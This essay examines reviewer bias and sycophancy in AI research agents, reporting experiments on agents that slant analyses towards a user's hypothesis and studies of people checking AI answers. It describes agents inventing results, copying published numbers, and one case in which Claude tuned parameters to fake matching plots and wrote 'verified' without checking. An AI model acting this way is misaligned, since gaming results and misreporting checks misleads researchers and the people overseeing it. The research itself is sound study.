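Reviewers can reasonably judge a method partly by its result, because a surprising result can be evidence that something went wrong. If a bathroom scale shows that you have lost 20 kilos overnight, you have good reason to suspect the scale, even if it looked fine yesterday.

Let s be the chance that a study is sound, before the reviewer sees the result. Let L be the chance that a sound study reports the result she expects. A flawed study might report anything, so assume that it reports the expected result half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives

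P(sound | expected result) = sL / (sL + (1 − s)/2)

The numerator is the chance that a study is sound and reports the expected result. The denominator adds the chance that it is flawed but reports that result anyway.

A behaviourist might be 90% sure that prizes don't spoil children's interest. If a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, it will agree with her when both are right or both are wrong, so L is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. An unsound study is assumed to agree with her half the time. If she thinks that 70% of studies are sound, an expected result should raise the chance that this one is sound to (0.7 × 0.82)/(0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 79%. A sound study gives an unexpected result with probability 0.18, so such a result should lower the chance to 46%.

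The two studies are 33 points apart despite having identical methods sections, yet the behaviourist has done nothing irrational. Mahoney's ratings of 4.2 and 2.4 therefore can't prove by themselves that his referees reasoned badly.

Hahn and Harris (2014) argue more broadly that psychologists are too quick to call a judgement biased when they have only shown that people with different beliefs judged the same evidence differently. Prior beliefs sum up earlier evidence, so using them usually makes a judgement more accurate. To show that a bias does harm, in their view, researchers need to show that people are wrong on average, in a range of situations, and with bad consequences. This is hard to show with ratings of an invented study, because there is no correct rating to compare them with.

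MacCoun adds another respectable reason for treating results differently, which is that mistakes can have unequal costs. Someone who must either accept or reject a claim should accept it only if its probability is above

p* = cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If acting on a false claim is four times as bad as ignoring a true one, the threshold for acting on a claim is 80%. A surgeon who worries about the side effects of unnecessary antibiotics could set a high threshold for recommending them and a lower one for leaving them out. But MacCoun points out that different thresholds justify different decisions, not different readings of the strength of the evidence. They might excuse a reviewer for recommending one version of the antibiotics trial over the other, but not for scoring the same methods section lower.

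### Errors that go unnoticed

A reviewer can use the formula to decide how suspicious to be before she examines a study, but it doesn't justify skipping the examination. In the behaviourist's example, even a study with an expected result has a 21% chance of being flawed, and the reviewer would find out whether it is by reading it carefully.

Lack of time can justify checking surprising results first, but Mahoney's referees each had 45 days to review a single manuscript. Every manuscript contained the same impossible division of eight children, which was a mistake regardless of what the referee thought about rewards.

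People also seem to keep checking for longer when they dislike the answer. MacCoun describes an experiment by Ditto and Lopez in which students tested themselves for an invented enzyme that was supposedly dangerous. Those who tested positive were more than twice as likely to repeat the test. Repeating a worrying test is sensible, but if only people who test positive do so, they will correct false positives but not false negatives. The students who tested positive also rated the disease as less serious, which suggests that they weren't only being careful.

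Less critical checking can double the proportion of flawed work among accepted reports. Suppose that 40 of every 100 reports are flawed, and that reviewers reject every report in which they find a flaw and accept the rest. If they detect 25% of the flawed reports, as Mahoney's referees did with welcome results, they accept 90 reports, of which 30 (33%) are flawed. If they detect 71.4%, as the referees did with unwelcome results, they accept about 71 reports, of which about 11 (16%) are flawed.

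This probably exaggerates the difference in practice, because the mistake in Mahoney's paper was easier to spot than most. Emerson's reviewers found only about 8% of the five planted errors in the positive version and 17% in the other. With these rates and one flaw in each bad report, the same calculation gives 38% of accepted reports flawed for the positive version and 36% for the other. The difference is small because even the more critical reviewers missed five out of six errors. When errors are subtle, reviewers' general inability to find them may be a bigger problem than their bias. Editors, and laboratories that rely on AI-written reports, could at least measure how much their reviewers miss by routinely planting known errors.

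Prior beliefs don't justify misreading a reported number either. In a follow-up experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked PhD students and early-career researchers how precise each study's main result was. They rated the precision of null results more than one standard deviation lower, even though the standard error was the same. In the grants example, the 95% uncertainty range is about 11 points wide in both versions.

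In the main experiment, economists who saw p-values marked null results down more for quality than those who saw standard errors. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Anyone who sets up a research agent could choose whether it reports p-values or standard errors.

### Counting the same belief twice

A reviewer can also mistakenly count her prior belief twice. Suppose the behaviourist, still 90% sure of her view, reads a study in which prizes did spoil the children's interest. If she is right about prizes, the chance of getting such a result is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.22, because either a sound study or a flawed one would have to give the wrong answer. If she is wrong, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78. Multiplying her prior odds of 9 to 1 by 0.22/0.78 gives about 2.5 to 1, so she should now be 72% sure.

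This calculation already allows for a 30% chance that the study is flawed. But she might count her prior belief twice without noticing, once when she judges the method and again when she judges the claim. Because she dislikes the result, she first lowers the chance that the study is sound from 70% to 46%. She then uses the lower figure to decide how much the study should change her mind about prizes, and ends up 81% sure instead of 72%.

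The error grows as evidence accumulates. After a second independent study with the same unwelcome result, she should be about 42% sure she is right, but if she makes the same mistake again, she will still be 62% sure.

In a 1979 experiment that MacCoun describes in detail, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. They gave each student two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in different states, and the other compared rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The researchers varied between students which method produced which result. Students on both sides preferred whichever study agreed with them, and they could find good reasons to prefer either method.

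After reading one study for each side, the students reported that their original views had become stronger. Lord and colleagues criticised the students for using evidence they had already filtered through their beliefs as fresh support for those beliefs, but not for being harder on the study they disagreed with. Later experiments have confirmed the biased ratings much more reliably than the strengthening of views, which often appears only when people describe how their own opinions have changed. Reviewers may therefore double-count their beliefs in this way less often than they go easy on studies they agree with.

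A later experiment by Lord and colleagues suggests that people don't fully endorse the extra trust they give to studies that support their beliefs. Telling participants to be unbiased made no difference to this extra trust, but asking them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed it. A reviewer who had carefully worked out that an expected result deserved more trust would have no reason to change her rating after this exercise.

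The case for extra trust also depends on the assumption that flawed studies agree with the reviewer only half the time. This is reasonable for random flaws, like a mislabelled sample, but not for the work of a sycophantic agent, whose errors tend to favour its user's opinion.

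## How AI agents come to report the result their user expects

A research agent can end up supporting its user's opinion for several reasons. Its developers may have trained the underlying model on people's approval, which people give more readily to answers they agree with. The user may reveal an opinion in the instructions or ask the agent to support it. An agent can also run dozens of analyses in an afternoon, and one of them will often fit the user's opinion even if the agent doesn't favour it.

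### Learning to agree

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually train it further on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If raters are as lenient towards answers they agree with as Mahoney's referees were, the training could lead the model to favour such answers.

People seem to like an AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss real conflicts from their own lives. A sycophantic AI made them more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using it. According to a summary by Stanford University (2026), they also became less empathetic, but still preferred the agreeable version. The study shows what people reward in conversations about personal conflicts,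 but it did not test how an agent analyses data for a research question.

Training on approval may not be the only cause. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest three others. A model may take a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples. It may continue in the direction the conversation is already going. Or the user's opinion may, late in the model's internal processing, override what it has learned. Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributes.

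Longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on self-contradictory mathematics problems and reports that GPT 5.2, at its high reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36% of them.

Bao and colleagues attribute the models' shortage of null hypotheses to their training text, because scientists rarely publish null results. They also examined almost 39 million papers and found that the share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing fits their explanation, but many other things in science also changed after 2022.

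### The same question with five framings

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) report the largest experiment on how instructions affect an agent's conclusions. They gave agents a dataset and a hypothesis, and told them exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents decided how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use, and then had to say whether the data supported the hypothesis.

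The agents tested three hypotheses. The first was that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Of the 29 human teams that had earlier tested this, 20 found significant evidence for it and 9 did not. The second was that programmers take longer when they are allowed to use AI, and the data for it came from a randomized trial. The third was that Americans who watch more national TV news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. The agents ran on four models from 2025, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

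The instructions came in five versions:

| Framing | What the instructions told the agent | Runs excluded by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | You suspect the hypothesis is false, so try hard to knock it down | 21% |
| Neutral | No opinion either way | 23% |
| Confident | You are already convinced, and a manuscript depends on the result | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
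| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, with an order to succeed no matter how | 57% |

A separate AI auditor then read the full record of every run, including the code and its output. It excluded runs with serious faults, such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity, and kept 3,303 of the 4,946. Among these, the share supporting the hypothesis differed between the sceptical and strongly confirmation-seeking framings by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for the programming trial.

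Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to fairly ordinary choices. In the programming trial, agents told to find support removed unusually long or short times more often, which can make an effect look bigger. In the football data, sceptical agents often accounted for the same player appearing many times. Agents told to find support used less cautious methods, which make an estimate look more precise. In the TV data, sceptical agents mostly used the survey's weights, while those told to find support favoured simpler, unweighted models.

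A statistician might defend any one of these choices, so auditing individual reports can't remove the bias. The audit did narrow the gap in p-values between the framings. Among the runs it rejected, the agents told to seek support had much more often searched for a good specification after seeing results, or restricted the sample in ways that changed the effect. But an evaluator who receives one of the remaining reports sees a reasonable analysis and can't tell how the agent would have analysed the same data for a sceptic.

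The 34- and 66-point differences compare an agent that expects to refute the hypothesis with one ordered to support it, so they don't measure the effect of only mentioning an opinion. In the football and programming data, the two framings that included an order to search produced lower p-values than the other three. An epidemiologist who only writes "I'm fairly sure night work raises blood pressure" is closer to the confident framing and should expect a smaller shift.

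Some of the agents' errors were unrelated to framing. In early trials, a technical fault stopped some agents from opening the data, and they wrote confident reports with invented results. Others repeated the published answer to the football question from memory. An evaluator who knew that answer would have found these reports convincing.

### Estimates and verdicts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a stated belief separately from that of an order to find support for it. Two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole study 20 times under each set of instructions.

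In one version, the instructions described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favours tougher immigration laws. In another, they told it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The researchers read each conclusion and recorded whether it supported the hypothesis:

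| Instructions | Claude Code: "supported" | Codex: "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Told to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The belief barely changed the estimates. Both agents' average effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, which is in the wrong direction. The small rise in supporting verdicts could be due to chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real increase, such as from 10% to 25%, which would matter to anyone relying on the reports.

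The instruction to select supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, but the agent's estimates changed much less. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from about 19% to 26%, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who looked only at the coefficients would have concluded that the instruction had little effect.

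Alizadeh and colleagues divide a study into two layers. The design layer contains the choices of data, variables and statistical model that produce the estimates. The verdict layer turns those estimates into a claim about the hypothesis, for example by a rule that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. They argue that variety in the design layer is useful because it shows whether a finding holds under different methods, while variety in the verdict layer only gives the analyst a choice of conclusions.

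Claude Code ran an average of 53 models per study, and with neutral instructions, a typical study produced about ten significant negative estimates. It still usually concluded that the hypothesis lacked support, because most of the other estimates were close to zero. If it had reported only the ten significant estimates, each statement in the report would have been accurate.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to the lack of a rule for what would count as support. With neutral instructions, Claude Code stated such a rule in advance in 11 of its 20 plans and quoted one in 10 of its conclusions. When told to select supporting results, it stated a rule in 8 plans and quoted one in only 2 conclusions. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended with a verdict of support.

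But the missing rules can't explain all of the supportive verdicts. Since 18 runs ended in support, at least 6 of the 8 runs that stated a rule must have ended that way. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs that stated a rule did. Claude Code also used strict rules that count how many estimates pass a test in only 2 runs, down from 6. In another run, it chose the more lenient of two tests after its main analysis had failed the stricter one. Fixing the verdict rule in advance would therefore help only if the rule is demanding and the agent applies it.

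Codex barely responded to the same instruction, and the two agents changed different parts of their methods. Results for one agent may therefore be a poor guide to how another behaves, or to how either behaves after an update.

### Sycophancy or obedience

An agent that selects supporting results when told to is following instructions, which isn't quite sycophancy. A sycophantic agent would lean towards an opinion that the user had mentioned without asking for support. The difference matters for anyone trying to fix the problem, but a co-author or reviewer who sees only the finished report can't tell which of the two happened.

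Asher and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents usually gave stable results and refused open requests to hunt for statistical significance. The agents did search for it when the request presented trying many specifications as a legitimate way to explore the data. Most researchers who want a particular result would presumably phrase their request in the second way, perhaps without noticing.

Skill at statistics is different from resistance to pressure to report the result a user expects. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) calls the first intelligence and the second integrity, and argues that reliable analysis needs both. A model that knows more statistics may also know more ways to reach a given result.

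Sometimes the agent finds the expected answer in the files it is given. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code from 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Ten of these were impossible to reproduce because necessary material was missing, and both agents correctly reported this every time. When the researchers added the published paper to the files, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents copied numbers from the paper.

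When the agents were also told to look for results matching the paper, the figures were 70% and 60%. For Claude Code, this added pressure made things no worse than the paper alone had. The experiment was small, with only 30 attempts per agent (three at each of ten tasks). Still, it is a good reason to keep earlier drafts and published results away from an agent whose job is to check them.

The same instruction slightly improved performance on the benchmark as a whole. Codex improved from 62% to 74%, mostly because it gave up less often when code failed to run. Knowing the right answer helps an agent notice its own mistakes, but it also helps the agent fake a success, and the final number looks the same in both cases.

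### The comparison with human researchers

Human researchers can also steer an analysis towards their views, although the best-known recent evidence is shaky. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the immigration study, in which 158 researchers in 71 teams had stated their views on immigration policy before analysing the data. According to an earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, teams that favoured immigration found that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it found more negative ones. Other participants rated the methods of teams with strong views lower.

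Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that the association between researchers' ideology and their findings depended on a coding error. The error effectively removed 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. The effect in people may therefore not exist, so it is risky to say that agents resist a political prior better than people do.

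Even before that correction, the teams' verdicts showed little sign of bias. In Alizadeh's comparison, 2 of the 24 teams most opposed to immigration concluded that it reduces support for social policy, and so did 2 of the 24 teams with moderate views. Comparing the teams with the agent is also uneven, because a researcher's politics may go back decades, whereas the agent's belief was one sentence at the top of its instructions. Nobody told the human teams to select results that supported the hypothesis, so we don't know how many would have done so.

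### Choosing among cheap analyses

A set of results can be biased even if the agent that produced it is not. In earlier studies, human teams took months to produce a few dozen analyses of one dataset. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that AI agents reproduce much of the same variation seen among human researchers. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns that agents make it fast and easy to search through specifications, which gives researchers more freedom that readers can't see.

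With neutral instructions, Claude Code reported support in two of 20 runs, or 10%. If each run were independent and had a 10% chance of reporting support, a user who ran the study five times would have a 41% chance of getting at least one supporting report (1 − 0.9⁵). With 20 runs, the chance would be 88%. A user who kept one supporting run and deleted the other 19 would have a competent report written by an agent that had not been told her opinion.

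The epidemiologist can get the result she expects without being dishonest. Suppose she expects a difference in blood pressure and the agent finds none. She wonders whether something went wrong, changes the instructions slightly and runs it again. When a difference appears, she stops, because the result now makes sense to her. The students who repeated the worrying enzyme test did much the same, but rerunning an agent takes less effort than repeating a medical test.

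An agent can try specifications in a single run until one looks right, then write up only that one. The user may never know how many it tried unless she keeps the full log. Bertran and colleagues kept complete records, so their auditor could check whether the numbers in a report came from real calculations, which someone reading only the report could not do.

### A physicist supervises Claude

The experiments don't show what happens over weeks of ordinary work, when a user wants a correct answer and never asks for a particular one. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes such a case. In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of theoretical physics at Harvard, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. He gave it only written instructions and never edited a file himself.

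After three days, he had a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched expectations. When he read it closely, he found that Claude, without being told to, had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the underlying errors. In this kind of physics, the theoretical curve should agree with a computer simulation, so anyone who knows the subject knows what a successful plot looks like.

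Schwartz had asked for the band showing the prediction's uncertainty in a later plot to include three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The result looked just as Schwartz had hoped. He also found that Claude would write "verified" without having checked, and that under repeated pressure it eventually gave him the answer he seemed to want.

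The most serious mistake was in the formula the whole paper depended on, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the mistake at first because the formula "looked good and was natural", then needed hours to confirm the problem. He is an expert and had deliberately chosen a calculation he could do himself, so a less experienced evaluator might never have found it.

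Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the details. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but he still found places where all three had missed the same terms, much as the laboratories that confirmed N-rays had all made the same mistake.

The final plot looks similar to the faked one, and Schwartz says he confirmed it with many cross-checks. He had expected roughly the right result, so he could not have detected the faking by comparing the faked plot with what he expected. He thinks the paper is a valuable contribution and that Claude made him about ten times faster.

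This is one person's account of one project, so it can't show how often this happens. It was published by the company that makes Claude, and newer models may do better. It also can't show whether Claude was trying to please Schwartz or was just careless, since some of its errors, like skipping 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, had nothing to do with what Schwartz expected.

### True examples that mislead

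Batista and Griffiths show that an AI can mislead people using only true examples if it chooses them to fit the user's hypothesis. Unlike faked plots, these examples contain no false data for someone to find.

They imagine a perfectly rational user who has seen some initial data, d₀, and formed a hypothesis, h*. She tells the AI what she thinks and receives new examples, d₁, d₂ and so on. After each one she updates by Bayes' rule:

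P(h | d₀, …, dₙ) ∝ P(h | d₀) × P(d₁ | h) × … × P(dₙ | h)

Each factor is the probability of an example if hypothesis h were true. If the AI draws its examples from the real world, the product gradually becomes largest for the hypothesis that best describes the world, and the user gets closer to the truth. A sycophantic AI instead draws them from the examples that h* predicts. The user doesn't know this and applies the same rule, so her confidence in h* keeps rising whether or not it is true.

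Suppose 100 users see the same initial data, and 70 then favour hypothesis A while 30 favour B. Each talks to a sycophantic AI for a long time. At the end, 70 are almost certain of A and 30 are almost certain of B. If A is true, 70 users are right, as many as before. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result that the average of the users' updated beliefs equals the belief they started with. This happens even if the users have no confirmation bias of their own, as long as they mistakenly assume that the AI's examples are a fair sample.

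They tested the idea with 557 people recruited online, using a variant of the 2-4-6 task. The rule this time was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and got another valid sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. After three rounds they gave a final guess. The researchers varied how the chatbot picked its sequences:

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
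|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" might see 8-10-12 from the chatbot that fitted its examples to the guess, and 2-8-14 from the one that contradicted it. The default chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to choose, but it affected people much as the confirming one did. With random sequences, people found the rule five times as often as with the default. (A fifth chatbot, told to be flattering, produced a discovery rate of 11.8%.)

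The confidence results are clearer than the discovery results, because the difference in discovery between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before their final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Participants also had little at stake in a five-minute number game. A scientist who has spent years on a question may be harder to sway, or may start out more confident.

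In research, the equivalent of 8-10-12 is a robustness check, an extra analysis meant to show that a result doesn't depend on one particular choice. If the epidemiologist asks for more evidence, the agent might report that the gap in blood pressure also appears among men, among smokers and among people over fifty. Even if all three findings are true, they should hardly affect her confidence if the agent looked at twelve subgroups and picked these. Bertran's confirmation-seeking instructions called for such a selection, a limited set of standard checks that all remained supportive.

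An agent can also fail to look for contrary evidence when no user has expressed a view. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had eleven language models play a version of the number game in which the models proposed the sequences themselves. The models mostly tested sequences that fitted their current guess, and the models that did this more tended to find the rule less often. Among the six that reasoned at length before answering, instructions to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

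### What an agreeing report is worth

The earlier formula for trusting an expected result assumed that half of all flawed studies agree with the evaluator. For a sycophantic agent that share, q, would be higher, and the formula becomes

P(sound | expected result) = sL / (sL + (1 − s)q)

Here s is still the chance that a report is sound before the evaluator sees its result, L is the chance that a sound report agrees with her, and q is the chance that a flawed one does. With the behaviourist's numbers, s = 0.7 and L = 0.82, a q of 0.5 gave a 79% chance that a report that agrees with her is sound. If q is 0.95, that chance falls to 0.574/(0.574 + 0.285), or 67%. This is below the 70% she started with, so agreement is no longer evidence that the report is sound. This happens whenever q is greater than L, because flawed reports then agree with her more often than sound ones do.

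An unexpected result now makes the report more likely to be sound, since an agent that leans towards her opinion would seldom contradict her by mistake. The chance that the report is sound rises to 0.126/(0.126 + 0.015), or 89%, whereas under the old assumption it fell to 46%.

Checking only the surprising results is therefore a bad idea. Out of 100 reports from such an agent, 30 are flawed. About 86 of the 100 match what the behaviourist expects, including 28 or 29 of the flawed ones. If she checks only the 14 or so that don't match, she will find one or two flawed reports and accept the others. If the flaws were equally likely to point either way, she would catch about half of them.

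An agreeing report can still give some weak support to the claim, because most of the agent's reports are sound. The behaviourist, who was 90% sure of her view about prizes, should become about 96% sure after reading one. A report that contradicts her should now lower her confidence to 54%, where before it would have lowered it to 72%. She should therefore do the opposite of Mahoney's referees, who judged the contrary report more harshly than the agreeing one.

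The 95% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured q for a real agent. When Alizadeh and colleagues only stated a belief, neither agent's verdicts changed detectably, so q may often be much lower. Under an explicit instruction, 90% of Claude Code's reports gave support. That figure covers all its reports, not just flawed ones, but it suggests that q can be very high when someone asks for support. The person who wrote the instructions can take that into account, but a co-author or referee can do so only if she gets the instructions along with the report.

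## Experiments on people who check AI-generated answers and papers

An evaluator who suspects that an agent has slanted its answer towards her opinion still has to find the mistake. The most direct evidence on how well people do this comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. These experiments mostly use questions with known answers, so the researchers can count how often people accept a wrong answer.

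### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew little about these subjects, and their first guesses were right only 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5 about each problem, typically for about seven minutes, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right.

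After the conversation, the average probability that participants gave to the model's answer had risen from 0.53 to 0.81. Their accuracy rose to 0.71, but they would have scored 0.75 by copying the model every time.

The 192 participants gave 768 answers, of which 71% were correct. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 mistakes but must also have rejected roughly 100 of its 576 correct answers, so checking introduced more errors than it removed.

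People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. On average, a conversation about the model's answer multiplied their odds that it was correct by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so even conversations about wrong answers left people more convinced of them.

It's also unclear how much of this skill would carry over to better models. In 20 of the 72 corrected mistakes, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer when the participant asked again. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the right answer from several of them. A model that made the same mistake consistently would have given them far fewer clues to the right answer.

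Recchia and colleagues also tested a remedy. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. These participants multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5 for the others, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. Overall accuracy was 0.73 with the arguments and 0.69 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments also made participants' stated probabilities less accurate, because participants became less sure of a model that was usually right. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

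In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% when two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, but fell from 61% to 60% when a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

The two experiments probably had different results because their AIs differed in accuracy. Rahman's single adviser was wrong about half the time, so anything that made people doubt it was likely to help. Recchia's model was right three times out of four, so doubting it was often a mistake. An evaluator therefore needs to know roughly how often her research agent is wrong before she can tell whether a remedy that lowers her trust in it will improve her judgement.

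### Twenty minutes of research per question

Seven minutes of chat gives people little time to check an answer, and people in online studies don't always try hard. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a shorter version of the task, and paid them $17.50 a question. Each freelancer answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

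Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 0.73 with it and 0.74 without it. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave of 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer, there was no clear difference. The lists may just have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction.

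More worryingly, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller than for correct answers, but it occurred even in the wave with the large bonus.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's reasoning. This could have happened on a question where freelancers chose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single word. GPT-4's list of things to check included whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". A freelancer who looked this up would have learned something true about Lojban, but both options begin with those words, so the check has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her confidence.

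An AI-written research report contains dozens of statements like this. The epidemiologist could confirm that the agent quoted the right formula, described the hospital correctly and cited real papers, and feel she had checked the report thoroughly. But if she never looked at the 412 missing people, she would have learned very little about whether night work raises blood pressure.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 may have failed on questions where the most easily found web pages support the wrong answer, in which case careful people with no bias would have tended towards the same wrong answers. Because the researchers didn't decide at random which questions GPT-4 got wrong, separating the two explanations would require showing different people opposite AI answers to the same question.

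Ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. Their results are only a hint, because the group is tiny and the researchers recruited it separately. Their average accuracy was 0.73, about the same as everyone else's, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 0.50 and 0.58. Most people who had seen the answers but not the list scored within two or three questions of their group's average, as you would expect if they usually ended up agreeing with GPT-4. Seeing the AI's answer may have lowered the scores of the best participants and raised those of the worst.

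### Another look at an earlier success

These results were disappointing partly because an earlier experiment had gone so well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable model while answering multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other came from QuALITY, a test about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

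| | People alone | Best result from the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% |

People using the model clearly did better than people alone or the model alone, although the figures come from only eight people. The researchers had hired ten but excluded one from each task for doing too well without help. Participants described cross-examining the model, asking for one fact at a time, and restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed. If these methods explained the improvement, they might also work on more capable systems.

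Recchia and colleagues reexamined the data and found that conversations about the exam questions were shorter when they ended in a correct answer. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in those conversations, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong answer. The gap was bigger in a second dataset from the same team, at 3.6 messages compared with 5.8. If cross-examination were responsible for the success, you might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often.

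They suggest that people often used a much simpler strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This can work well. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 60. Alone, she gets 40 + 15, or 55. The model gets 28 of her 40 right and 36 of the other 60, for a total of 64. If she answers her own 40 and copies the model on the rest, she scores 40 + 36, or 76. These totals are close to the real ones, even though nobody in the example detects an error by examining the model's reasoning.

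The strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. If the model also got her 40 questions right, it would score 76 alone and she would add nothing. An evaluator who relies on her own knowledge of a field can therefore be good at checking today's agent but useless at checking its successor, even if she reads just as carefully.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. People presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if every extra message helped. The pattern was also missing from the story questions, where people could look for the relevant passage themselves. The original success probably had more than one cause.

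### Advice that contradicts a person's belief

Recchia's participants were not experts, and the models they checked date from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so it's unclear whether people would now do better or worse.

For observer expectancy, it matters more that the participants had hardly any opinion about the questions. Before they saw the model's reasoning, they gave its answer a probability of about 0.5. They expected the model to be right, but that is an expectation about the source. The experiments don't show what would have happened if the participants had believed one of the answers for ten years.

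The COVID-19 experiment comes closer, because Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Participants judged each claim before talking to the single adviser, which then argued for a side chosen at random. When the adviser defended a false answer, participants ended up rejecting it in 19% of 90 sessions if they had already given that answer themselves, and in 49% of 140 sessions if it contradicted their own.

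Agreement may not explain all of this large difference, because the people who disagreed with the false answer were right to begin with and may have known more about the claim. They would probably have done better even if both groups had been equally critical of the adviser. The same problem arises in any experiment where the only possible error is the wrong answer. To avoid it, an experiment needs a flaw unrelated to which side is true, such as an arithmetic mistake.

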